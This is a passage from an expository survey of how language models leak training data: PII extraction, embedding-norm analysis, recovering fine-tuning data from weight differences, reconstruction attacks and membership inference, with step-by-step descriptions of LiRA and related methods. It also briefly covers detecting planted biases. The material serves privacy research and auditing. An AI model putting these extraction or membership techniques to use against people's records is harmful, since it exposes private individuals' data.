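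*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested Pythia models on 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Given up to 80 tokens of the preceding text, the model with 6.9 billion weights completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses but only about 4% of the phone numbers (six of 142). The smallest model tested, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7% of all the items.

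These figures may include guesses. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many apparent leaks come from clues in the prompt. They tested multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each email address or phone number appeared in the text before it. Their largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. Nearly all of these completions came from prompts that contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When the prompt contained less than half of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero.

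A correct guess also exposes the address, but if any competent model can guess it from a name, publishing one more model adds little risk.

Nazare and colleagues ran their translation test for another purpose, but it also helps separate guessing from memorization. A faithful translation changes the words but should keep any names and digits in the prompt, so a guess based on those clues should still succeed. GPT-J correctly completed 495 of 3,000 phone numbers from the English text but only 18 from the French translation, although it still wrote a phone number in about half of its French answers. Clues in the prompt can't easily explain that drop, which suggests that GPT-J had memorized most of the 495 along with the text around them. Llama 3.2 3B, however, recovered about 90% as many Twitter handles in French as in English. Nazare and colleagues take this as a sign that the model links the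 two languages internally, but handles often resemble their owners' names, so guessing may account for some of it.

The results of Luo and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the hundreds of Enron addresses that came from prompts with no content. Some of those may be guesses as well, since company addresses follow a pattern and office phone numbers often share all but their last few digits. The other likely reason is repetition in the training data. Across all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in that data (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (27%). Most of the increase came above 13 occurrences. For phone numbers, the rate rose from 1.4% to 26%.

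In this respect, the results on books also apply to personal data. Models memorize some famous books because so many websites quote them, and a private person's details can be repeated just as often. An email signature, for example, appears again in every reply that quotes the message. Someone whose phone number is on a single web page is at much lower risk from these attacks than someone whose number is at the bottom of a hundred archived emails.

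None of these four studies measured home addresses, and the largest model they tested had 13 billion weights. Subramani and colleagues found that larger models generally leaked more, as did Makhlouf and colleagues. In the Pythia family, a model about nine times the size of another produced some 40 times as many real email addresses from the empty layouts. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B could therefore hold considerably more contact details than these figures suggest, unless its developer removed them before training.

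## Reading training data from the parameters themselves

Prompting can extract some training text even through an API. Someone with a model's weights, or parameters, can also study those numbers directly, and some leaks are possible only that way.

### The length of a token's vector

A language model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The table has one row per token, and in gpt-oss each row is a vector of 2,880 numbers. The length (or norm) of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

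These lengths can hint at which tokens occurred in the training text. Many developers use weight decay, a setting that shrinks each weight by a tiny fraction at every training step. If a token occurs in the text, the gradient also moves its row. If it never occurs, its row may only shrink, and after $T$ steps its length is

$$\|e_T\| = \|e_0\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

Here $\|e_0\|$ is the starting length, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay.

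In September 2025 an outside analyst measured the lengths of the embedding rows in gpt-oss, which has one row for each of its 201,088 tokens. About 936 rows had a length of around 2, while the longest were over 240. The analyst attributed the short rows to weight decay and inferred that their tokens had probably never occurred in training. This revealed little about OpenAI's data, since nearly all of these tokens were reserved markers or single bytes that rarely stand alone in text.

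The long rows were more surprising. The English tokens with long rows included "accordingly", "code" and "Moreover", perhaps because the last stage of training concentrated on reasoning and programming. But phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites also had long rows, although weight decay should have shortened the rows of such rare tokens. The analyst had no firm explanation for this, so a long row is not good evidence that a token was common.

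The analyst then asked five OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese phrases, four times each. A model receives a token as a number, without its spelling, so it can translate the token reliably only if it learned the meaning in training. All five correctly translated the name of a Chinese nationalist website every time, but for some other phrases, no model ever gave a correct translation. Three of the five were versions of GPT-5, whose weights are not public. GPT-5 has the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so the open weights helped the analyst choose what to ask a closed model.

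This is fairly good evidence that certain phrases were in the training data, but not that OpenAI trained on the websites themselves. The phrases the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub, which hosts spam but also lists of phrases for moderators to block. The models could have learned the phrases from those lists.

The inference from short rows has held up in a model with published training data. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found 251 rows with almost no length in OLMoE. None of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data, and every token that did occur had a row with a length of at least 0.11. The sample is a tiny part of the 5.13 trillion tokens OLMoE was trained on, so it can't show that the 251 tokens never occurred. However, 250 of the rows had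 shrunk to lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, which is about what the formula predicts for a row that no gradient ever moved.

The inference fails for models that use the same table for input and output. Such a model gives every token a probability at every step, so training keeps adjusting all the rows, including those of tokens that never occur. Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for usable tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 models with a shared table.

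The short rows in gpt-oss have lengths well above zero. Weight decay may have had little to do with their length, since a row of 2,880 random starting values with a typical size of 0.04 would already have a length of about 2. Whether or not weight decay shrank these rows, the gradient probably never moved them much, so their tokens were probably absent from the training data or very rare in it. The analyst also suggested using the short rows to estimate how many training steps OpenAI took, but that works only if weight decay shrank them.

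Another way to study the vocabulary is to look for groups of tokens that the output table treats alike. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, did this with a standard matrix decomposition, without running the models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the most coherent group consisted of English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, which suggests that Google trained on many digitized old books. This is plausible, but Miyashita couldn't check it without access to the training data.

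None of this reveals much about individual people, because a person's name or phone number usually consists of several tokens, each of which also appears in plenty of unrelated text.

### What changed between two checkpoints

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model reveals more. The method that Morris and colleagues developed for approximating fine-tuning data with public documents works as follows:

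1. Collect a large pool of public text. If the model is a classifier, use the fine-tuned model to label each document.
2. For each document, calculate how training on it would change the weights. To save computation, the researchers used only the model's last layer and compressed each result to 4,096 numbers.
3. Compare these changes with the difference between the two models.
4. Add documents one at a time, choosing a set whose combined change points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

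If $\theta_0$ is the base model, $\theta_f$ the fine-tuned model, and $u(x)$ the change that document $x$ would cause, the aim is to find a set of documents $B$ with a high value of

$$\sum_{x \in B} u(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 3 and the second by 1. If training on a document would raise them by 2 and 1, that document scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A document that would lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 2 scores −1, so it is a poor match.

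A document's effect also changes during training, so the researchers blended the two models' weights in several proportions and repeated the calculation for each blend.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2 medium, to sort articles from the AG News dataset into four subjects. They then used the method to select 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. The new model classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 65.6% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. A model trained on the passages with the highest individual scores classified 48% correctly, probably because those passages were too similar to each other.

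They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on web documents from the MSMARCO dataset and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about each token as about a coin toss. Training on the selected text brought perplexity down to 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random text and 2.0 for the real data.

These results show that the weights reveal what kind of text would be a useful substitute for the fine-tuning data, but not that the method finds the original records. In the MSMARCO experiment, the selected text was hardly closer to the real data in vocabulary or meaning than random text was. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, just choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well as the full method (2.63 against 2.61), so some of the gain may have little to do with the difference in weights.

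The researchers also tried mixing the real fine-tuning data into the pool. The results improved as its share rose from about 10% to 90%, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might be able to locate leaked data this way. But random choices from the pool would also improve as that share rose. And if the fine-tuning data is a hospital's private notes, a search of public documents can't find them.

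*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) uses differences in behaviour between the base and fine-tuned models to improve extraction of the fine-tuning examples, and reports better results than earlier methods. This is closer to the prompting attacks, but it also uses the base model.

Other methods recover a description of the data. Goel, Kim and colleagues (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known topic that it would mention only if the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes such a copy describe what it was fine-tuned on. On 100 new topics, the descriptions scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. Without the adapter, asking the model directly scored 1.21 and asking it 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38,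 because the questioner didn't know the code.

In a second experiment, each copy was trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter recovered a headline for the event but not the stories. An adapter trained for one of these tasks was essentially useless for the other. *W2T* (2026) can predict attributes of adapters' training data, such as facial features in a set of photographs, from the adapters' weights alone.

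Diff Mining, the method from Kocher and colleagues, compares logits and needs the full list of them from both models, but it doesn't inspect the weights. The researchers run the two models on ordinary web text, note at each position which tokens' logits fine-tuning has raised most, and count which tokens come up most often. This worked better than an earlier method, even when the researchers had mixed the fine-tuning text with twice as much unrelated text. In a model with deliberately planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of them.

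Diff Mining can also separate several topics. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and about comments in code, one group of tokens concerned cakes and another concerned programming. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the fine-tuning documents. An attacker could learn the subject and even the layout of a company's private documents without recovering a sentence from them. This matters for unlearning too, because someone could make a similar comparison between checkpoints from before and after a deletion.

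### Working backwards from the weights

A more ambitious attack would reconstruct the training data from one finished set of weights, with no base model and no pool of candidates. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this for small image classifiers. They trained networks on 500 images to distinguish, for example, animals from vehicles. For networks of this kind, under certain conditions, long training leads to weights that satisfy the following equation, apart from their overall scale:

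$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x_i$ is a training image, and $y_i$ is its class, written as 1 or −1. $\Phi$ is the network's output, $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ measures how that output changes with each weight, and $\lambda_i$ is how much the image contributes. The attacker knows the weights but not the images. The researchers started with 1,000 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels and the values of $\lambda_i$ until the right-hand side came close to the actual weights. Dozens of the resulting images were recognizable but noisy copies of training images.

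The attack can recover only the images closest to the boundary between the two classes, since $\lambda_i$ is zero for all the others. It also benefits from having more equations than unknowns. Each weight gives one equation, so the animal and vehicle network gave about 4 million equations for the roughly 1.5 million pixel values in its 500 training images. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) describes this surplus as the theoretical basis for such attacks. In language model pretraining, the unknowns outnumber the equations. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 for each weight.

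A fine-tuning set might be small enough, but text poses another problem. The attack changes each pixel slightly and checks whether the match improves. An attacker can't do this with words, because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "Alice" and "Bob". Morris and colleagues therefore selected existing documents.

Training text is much harder to recover from finished weights than from gradients, because the weights combine the effects of every update in the training run. Attackers can reconstruct exact text from gradients, which several organizations share instead of data when they train a model together in federated learning. *SOMP* (2026) describes an earlier method for doing this, DAGER, and proposes a new one for larger batches. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) discusses how the number of tokens used to compute a gradient limits these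 attacks.

How well the equation identifies the training data is also uncertain, even for images. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, infinitely many other datasets satisfy the equation equally well, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. An attacker therefore needs some prior knowledge, such as the range of possible pixel values. In the paper's experiments, the attack was less accurate when the attacker had less of this knowledge.

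Nobody seems to have scaled this kind of reconstruction to language models. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended it to classifiers with more than two classes, trained on up to 5,000 images, and left text to future work. *ImpMIA* (2025) still describes these attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly very simple networks.

In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (October 2026), Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum also studied small image classifiers, trained on 50 to 1,000 images. They found that leakage depends heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Networks trained with a recent optimizer called Muon leaked most, and those trained with the more common Adam leaked least. This is mildly reassuring for models trained with Adam, but the researchers stress that it is no formal guarantee.

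### How much the weights can hold

No method can recover more from the weights than they store. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in small models, a model with 70 billion weights could hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 GB. Spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, that is about one sixtieth of a bit per token. Even text with a perplexity of 2 takes one bit per token to store exactly, so the weights could hold at most about a sixtieth of such a corpus.

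Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test with random data and found about 0.8 bits per weight. At 0.5 bits, the low end of the range from Nguyen and colleagues, the same 70-billion-weight model would hold about 4 GB. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision of the weights raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Repetition matters more. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a measurement of 2 bits per weight when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each one 100 times. Morris and colleagues also showed their models each random string hundreds of times or more. In pretraining, a model sees most documents far less often, so it probably memorizes less than its capacity allows.

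Capacity is much less of a limit for fine-tuning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per weight in an adapter for a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could hold 2.5 megabytes, roughly the size of the 10,000 short articles in the AG News experiment as plain text.

Morris and colleagues also tested models on ordinary text after carefully removing duplicates. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. But real training sets contain duplicates, and models also memorize a few rare passages.

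A low average therefore doesn't protect any particular person. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so 252 billion bits could hold more than seven billion of them if the weights stored nothing else. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites results for individual documents in which a good overall score hid leaks concentrated in a few records. If a training set contains the contact details of 100 million people and the model memorizes 0.1% of them, 100,000 people are exposed, and the average doesn't identify them.

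## Membership inference

A model may predict a record slightly better because it trained on that record, even if it retains too little of the record for anyone to extract. Membership inference uses this difference to decide whether a given record was in the training data.

The idea of membership inference comes from genomics. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) recounts how Homer and colleagues showed that an attacker could tell from published genomic statistics whether a particular genome was in the database used to compute them. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to classifiers, including ones trained on hospital discharge records.

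### Two kinds of error

Membership inference tests the null hypothesis that the model was trained without a given record. The attacker calculates a score, such as the model's loss on the record, and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members (records that were in the training data) that the attacker correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags by mistake. A looser threshold raises both rates.

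Researchers often summarize the results for all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a random member gets a more suspicious score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that such averages hide what matters for privacy. Suppose one attack determines membership with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first reveals anyone's membership with confidence. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

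The simplest attack flags every record with a low loss as training data. On one image classifier, it was right about 60% of the time when half the images were members of the training set. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images have a low loss even if the model never trained on them, just as any language model has a low loss on "Thank you for your email", whether or not that sentence was in its training data.

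### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by estimating what the loss on each record would be with and without training on it. It works as follows:

1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data and draw many random subsets.
2. Train a reference model on each subset, using the target's architecture and training method. Half of the reference models should train on the record in question and half should not.
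3. Measure each reference model's loss on the record. This gives one group of "in" losses and one group of "out" losses.
4. Fit a normal distribution to each group. (For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues first rescale the model's confidence so that a normal distribution fits.)
5. Measure the target model's loss on the record and compare how likely it is under the two distributions.

The score is the ratio

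$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the target model's loss on the record, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses in each group of reference models. Suppose the reference models that trained on a letter have an average loss of 2.0 on it, the others average 2.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 20, which means this loss is about 20 times as likely if the letter was in the training data. For "Thank you for your email", the two distributions would be nearly the same and the ratio would stay close to 1. Differential privacy protects records by keeping the two distributions close together.

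A version that needs less compute leaves out the "in" models, so the attacker can train all the reference models before choosing any records to test. It is only slightly less accurate.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training set members for one image classifier, while the earlier attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested identified at most 2.2%. For a small language model trained for 20 passes over its text, LiRA identified 1.4%.

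### Pretrained language models

LiRA is expensive because it requires training reference models, and few attackers could afford to pretrain even one large language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it at a moderate scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* to find out whether weak results on language models came from weak attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. They trained each of the largest models on more than 20 billion tokens. For each attack, they used 128 reference models, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

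The researchers first followed common practice, training each model on about 20 tokens per weight and showing it each text once. LiRA did better than chance on every model, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The model with 1 billion weights scored 0.553. Vulnerability did not rise steadily with model size when the training data grew with the model, but larger models were more vulnerable when the researchers kept the dataset the same size.

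Membership inference has had limited success partly because a single exposure to a text changes the model very little. When a model with 44 million weights trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For a model with 140 million weights, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Results for individual texts were also unstable. For many, the chance of correct identification was close to one half, and retraining with the data in a different order could reverse the classification. Longer texts and those from late in training were easier to identify.

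Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how well weaker attacks, the kind an outsider has the resources to run, would work. Larger models may be even harder to attack. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per weight, about a hundred times the ratio in these experiments. If the trend at a fixed dataset size continues, a typical text that appears once in its training data should be very hard to identify, though nobody has run the full attack at that scale.

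These scores are lower than the AUC of about 0.8 reported earlier for attacks that need much less compute. But many of the earlier evaluations used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a benchmark whose members date from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after the start of 2023. An article about a balloon over North America in February 2023 is plainly a non-member, and a program could sort many such articles correctly by looking for dates, without running the model. A difference in topic between the two groups causes the same problem. When researchers draw both groups from the same source, as Hayes and colleagues did, the attacks that need less compute often barely beat random guessing.

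### The argument that weights add nothing

LiRA uses only the model's loss on a record. Someone with the weights can also inspect gradients and internal values, and it seems natural that these would help. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, prove that they do not, given an assumption about training. They treat training as partly random and assume that the probability of ending up with weights $\theta$ depends only on the total loss over the training records $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

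$$P(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)\right)$$

Here $r$ is a constant that is larger when training is more random. Adding a record $z$ to the training set adds one term to this sum. The evidence that $z$ was a member is then

$$\frac{P(\theta \mid z \text{ in})}{P(\theta \mid z \text{ out})} = \exp\left(\frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{r}\right)$$

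where $\tau(z)$ is the typical loss on $z$ of models that never trained on it. The weights appear on the right-hand side only through the loss. If two models have the same loss on Alice's letter, the evidence is the same for both, even if all their weights differ. The attacker still has to estimate $\tau(z)$, for example with reference models, but the target's weights don't help with that.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still treats attacks that use only a model's outputs as the standard benchmark, partly because they are nearly as effective as attacks that use the weights.

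Even if the theorem applied exactly, publishing the weights would help many attackers. In this literature, a "black-box" attacker usually knows the model's loss on the record. Anyone can calculate that loss from public weights, but not from a chat service that returns only text. The theorem therefore compares public weights with an API that reveals more than usual.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reply that the assumption about training is wrong. The assumption fits a procedure that takes steps shrinking towards zero and adds carefully chosen random noise. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of records, takes steps of noticeable size, and its randomness comes from which records are in each batch. The probability of reaching particular weights therefore also depends on the gradients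 and on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights change.

From this, Suri and colleagues derive a new score that requires the weights to calculate. Besides the loss, it mainly measures how far training on the record would move the weights, and how well that movement lines up with the effect of the other training records. On a dataset of shopping records, their attack identified 7.5% of members and LiRA identified 1.0%, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On two image datasets the results were close, and LiRA did slightly better on one.

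The attack also requires every other record in the training set, and it performs far worse without them. Having those records doesn't explain its whole advantage, since an attack that had them but used only the loss reached a lower AUC (0.737 against 0.791). But someone who downloads a model rarely has all but one of its training records. Wu and Cao also include the full training set in their definition of white-box access, and conclude that such attacks suit a developer's internal checks better than real attackers.

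Scale is another obstacle. The networks in these experiments were tiny, some with a single hidden layer of 32 units. A full table of curvature for a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries, although Suri and colleagues show that an approximation works almost as well on their small networks. They also derived the score for stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam. Their reply shows that the loss is not always enough, but it leaves open how much more an attacker could learn from the weights of a large language model.

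### Attacks that use attention or gradients

Two attacks from 2026 reportedly achieve near-perfect results using the internal values of language models. If the results hold up, they are strong evidence against the view that the loss is enough for membership inference.

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) infers membership from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others in the text. The attacker measures how attention patterns change from layer to layer, and how they shift when tokens are dropped or replaced, or when an unrelated passage is added at the start. The attacker then trains a small classifier on these measurements from known members and non-members. On the WikiMIA benchmark, the attack identified up to 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

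Zhang and colleagues criticize benchmarks like WikiMIA, which uses older Wikipedia text as members and newer text as non-members. A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to recognize the newer text from its attention patterns, even if membership had no effect on those patterns. The main comparisons are with other attacks, but the most informative comparison would be with a classifier that sees only the text.

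The researchers also tested Pythia models on MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile. Their attack reached an AUC of 0.99 or more on GitHub code. But perplexity alone scored 0.86 to 0.88, far above what LiRA achieved in the controlled experiments, which suggests that the code in the training data differs from the code outside it in some way besides membership. The scores were just as high for Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. On general web pages, perplexity scored 0.52 to 0.54 and the attention attack scored 0.66 to 0.71. This may be a real gain from using the weights, but confirming it would require a text-only comparison.

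Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, give the model a question and its answer, change the weights by one small gradient step that makes the answer less likely, and measure how the loss, the answer's logit and the model's internal values change. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict membership. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.9998 in tests on three models and three datasets.

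These tests were unusually easy. The researchers had fine-tuned each model on the members to make it memorize them. The non-members were facts from after the model's pretraining or questions paired with wrong answers. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will assign a low probability to "Lyon" as an answer, whatever was in the fine-tuning data, so the attack may partly be separating true statements from false ones.

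The baselines also look weak. Perplexity scored about 0.50 for Llama 3.2 on WikiMIA questions, which is surprising for a model that had just memorized half of them. The main comparison also omits LiRA. The gradient step seems to contribute little, since the AUC for Llama fell only from 0.960 to 0.950 when Ranjan and colleagues removed every measurement taken after it.

Neither paper clearly explains why its attack works. Each states in one place that members react more strongly than non-members to a disturbance, and in another that they react less strongly. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, including a difference that comes from how the texts were chosen. For now, these attacks are weak evidence that someone with the weights can do much better than someone who knows only the loss.

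### Small fine-tuning sets

Membership inference attacks work better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data because the dataset is small and the model often goes through it several times. If the base model is public, the attacker can also use it as a reference model instead of training 128 others.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, subtract the fine-tuned model's loss on each token from the base model's. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts for three epochs. Average loss per token fell by 0.393 on texts in the fine-tuning set and by 0.331 on other texts from the same source.

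Averaging over a whole text loses some of this signal. A technical term that is common throughout the fine-tuning data becomes much easier to predict in both members and non-members, and a few such terms can dominate the average. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. Raising the probability of the common terms lowers the probability of other words, but the drop is smaller for words in the texts the model trained on.

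Chen and colleagues slide short windows along the text and record only whether the fine-tuned model did better than the base model in each one, so an extreme token can affect only the windows that contain it. Across eleven datasets, this attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

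A membership inference attack needs only the model's loss on each token, which some API software can also return. If a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its notes and publishes the resulting model, attackers need only the notes they want to test.

### A thousand members in a million

How far to trust a positive result depends on what share of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker has 1,000,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data, and an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The attack correctly flags 50 members but also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members, so only about one in 200 flagged records is a member.

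Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, which deals with classifiers, use a general formula for the share of accusations that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of candidates who are members, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the window-based attack's 14.6% true positive rate, precision in the example rises only to 1.4%. Jebreel and colleagues argue that a serious attack should have a precision of at least 95%. To reach that while finding 50 members, the attacker could wrongly flag only two or three of the 999,000 non-members.

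A membership inference attack is more useful when the attacker has already narrowed the list of candidates. With a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, the attack's precision is 36% if 10% of the candidates are members and 83% if half are. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by five either way, so it is most reliable when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a person's data was used in training.

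### When membership is harmful

Since the attacker must supply the record, learning that it was in the training data often adds little to what the attacker already knows. Someone who holds Alice's full clinical note, for instance, already has her diagnosis. Suri and colleagues say that membership inference is not a serious privacy risk in itself in most scenarios, and that researchers mainly use it as a proxy for other leaks.

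The harm is greater when a record looks harmless but its presence in the dataset reveals something sensitive. Suppose an addiction clinic publishes a model fine-tuned on its intake forms, which begin with a line giving the patient's name, date of birth and address. An employer could write that line for each member of staff without knowing anything about their health. If the test worked, a positive result would reveal who had been a patient. However, a line this short would give a weak signal, and the employer would have to guess the form's layout.

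Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership of such a dataset can be a privacy violation, but doubt that an attacker can use membership to learn a confidential detail with certainty. If the data covers only part of a population, someone else may match what the attacker knows, so the person can deny being the one in the data. If it covers everyone, membership is already known. This argument is stronger for records of age and postcode than for a line with a full name and address. Certainty is also a high standard, since an employer may reject an applicant on suspicion alone, which would do harm even if the suspicion were wrong.

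Membership in a general web crawl rarely harms anyone, but it matters to an author who wants to show that a developer used their work.

### Membership as proof of use

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference cannot convincingly prove that a model was trained on a particular text. To persuade a court, a writer would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when the developer did not use the text. That requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had trained on everything except that text. Outsiders usually don't know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model would cost too much. With public weights, they can compute the model's exact loss on the text, but they still lack the retrained model to compare it with.

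Researchers have tried several substitutes. Text written after the training cutoff differs in date from the training text, as in the flawed benchmarks. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the texts were in the training data.

An author could also compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because so many web articles mention him.

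Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. This error may not protect a patient, since a near-copy of Alice's form still points to Alice. But in court, a developer could argue that the model had trained on a similar text from somebody else.

Zhang and colleagues propose three methods that can soundly prove a model trained on particular data. One is to hide a random string, or canary, in a page before publishing it. Suppose the page's author picks one of 1,000 possible strings at random, and the model later has a lower loss on that string than on the other 999. If the model had not trained on the string, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 1,000. With public weights, the author can calculate all 1,000 losses without anyone's permission. But the method doesn't work for pages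 already published without a canary, and a canary that appears only once may not measurably affect the model's loss.

Another method is to watermark the text by subtly favouring certain words, chosen with a secret key, and then to check whether the model's output favours the same words. The third is to extract the text from the model, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long and distinctive passage by chance.

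However, extraction can miss texts that membership inference detects. Hayes and colleagues started with a pool of texts, half of which were members of one model's training data, and took the 1,000 that LiRA rated most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members. Even the easiest of them to extract would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

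## What an unlearning claim means for public weights

Suppose a developer learns that its released model has memorized Alice's phone number. It can train a new model without the number (exact unlearning), or it can edit or further train the existing model until it behaves as if it had never seen the number (approximate unlearning). Retraining a large language model for every request would cost far too much, so most methods are approximate. Either way, the developer may then announce that the model has forgotten the number, which could mean any of four things:

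- The model no longer produces the number when someone asks for it.
- The model doesn't produce the number under attack either.
- The weights no longer hold the number.
- Nobody is still using a copy that holds the number.

### What each claim would take

An API operator can stop a model from producing the number without changing its weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, describes methods that alter the prompt, filter the model's reasoning or edit its internal values as it runs. Like output filters, these methods have no effect when someone runs the weights privately without them, so an unlearning claim based on them means little for an open-weight model.

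A claim that the model withstands attack is stronger, but its value depends on which attacks the developer tried. For public weights, those attacks need to include fine-tuning and quantization.

For the claim that the weights no longer hold a fact, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

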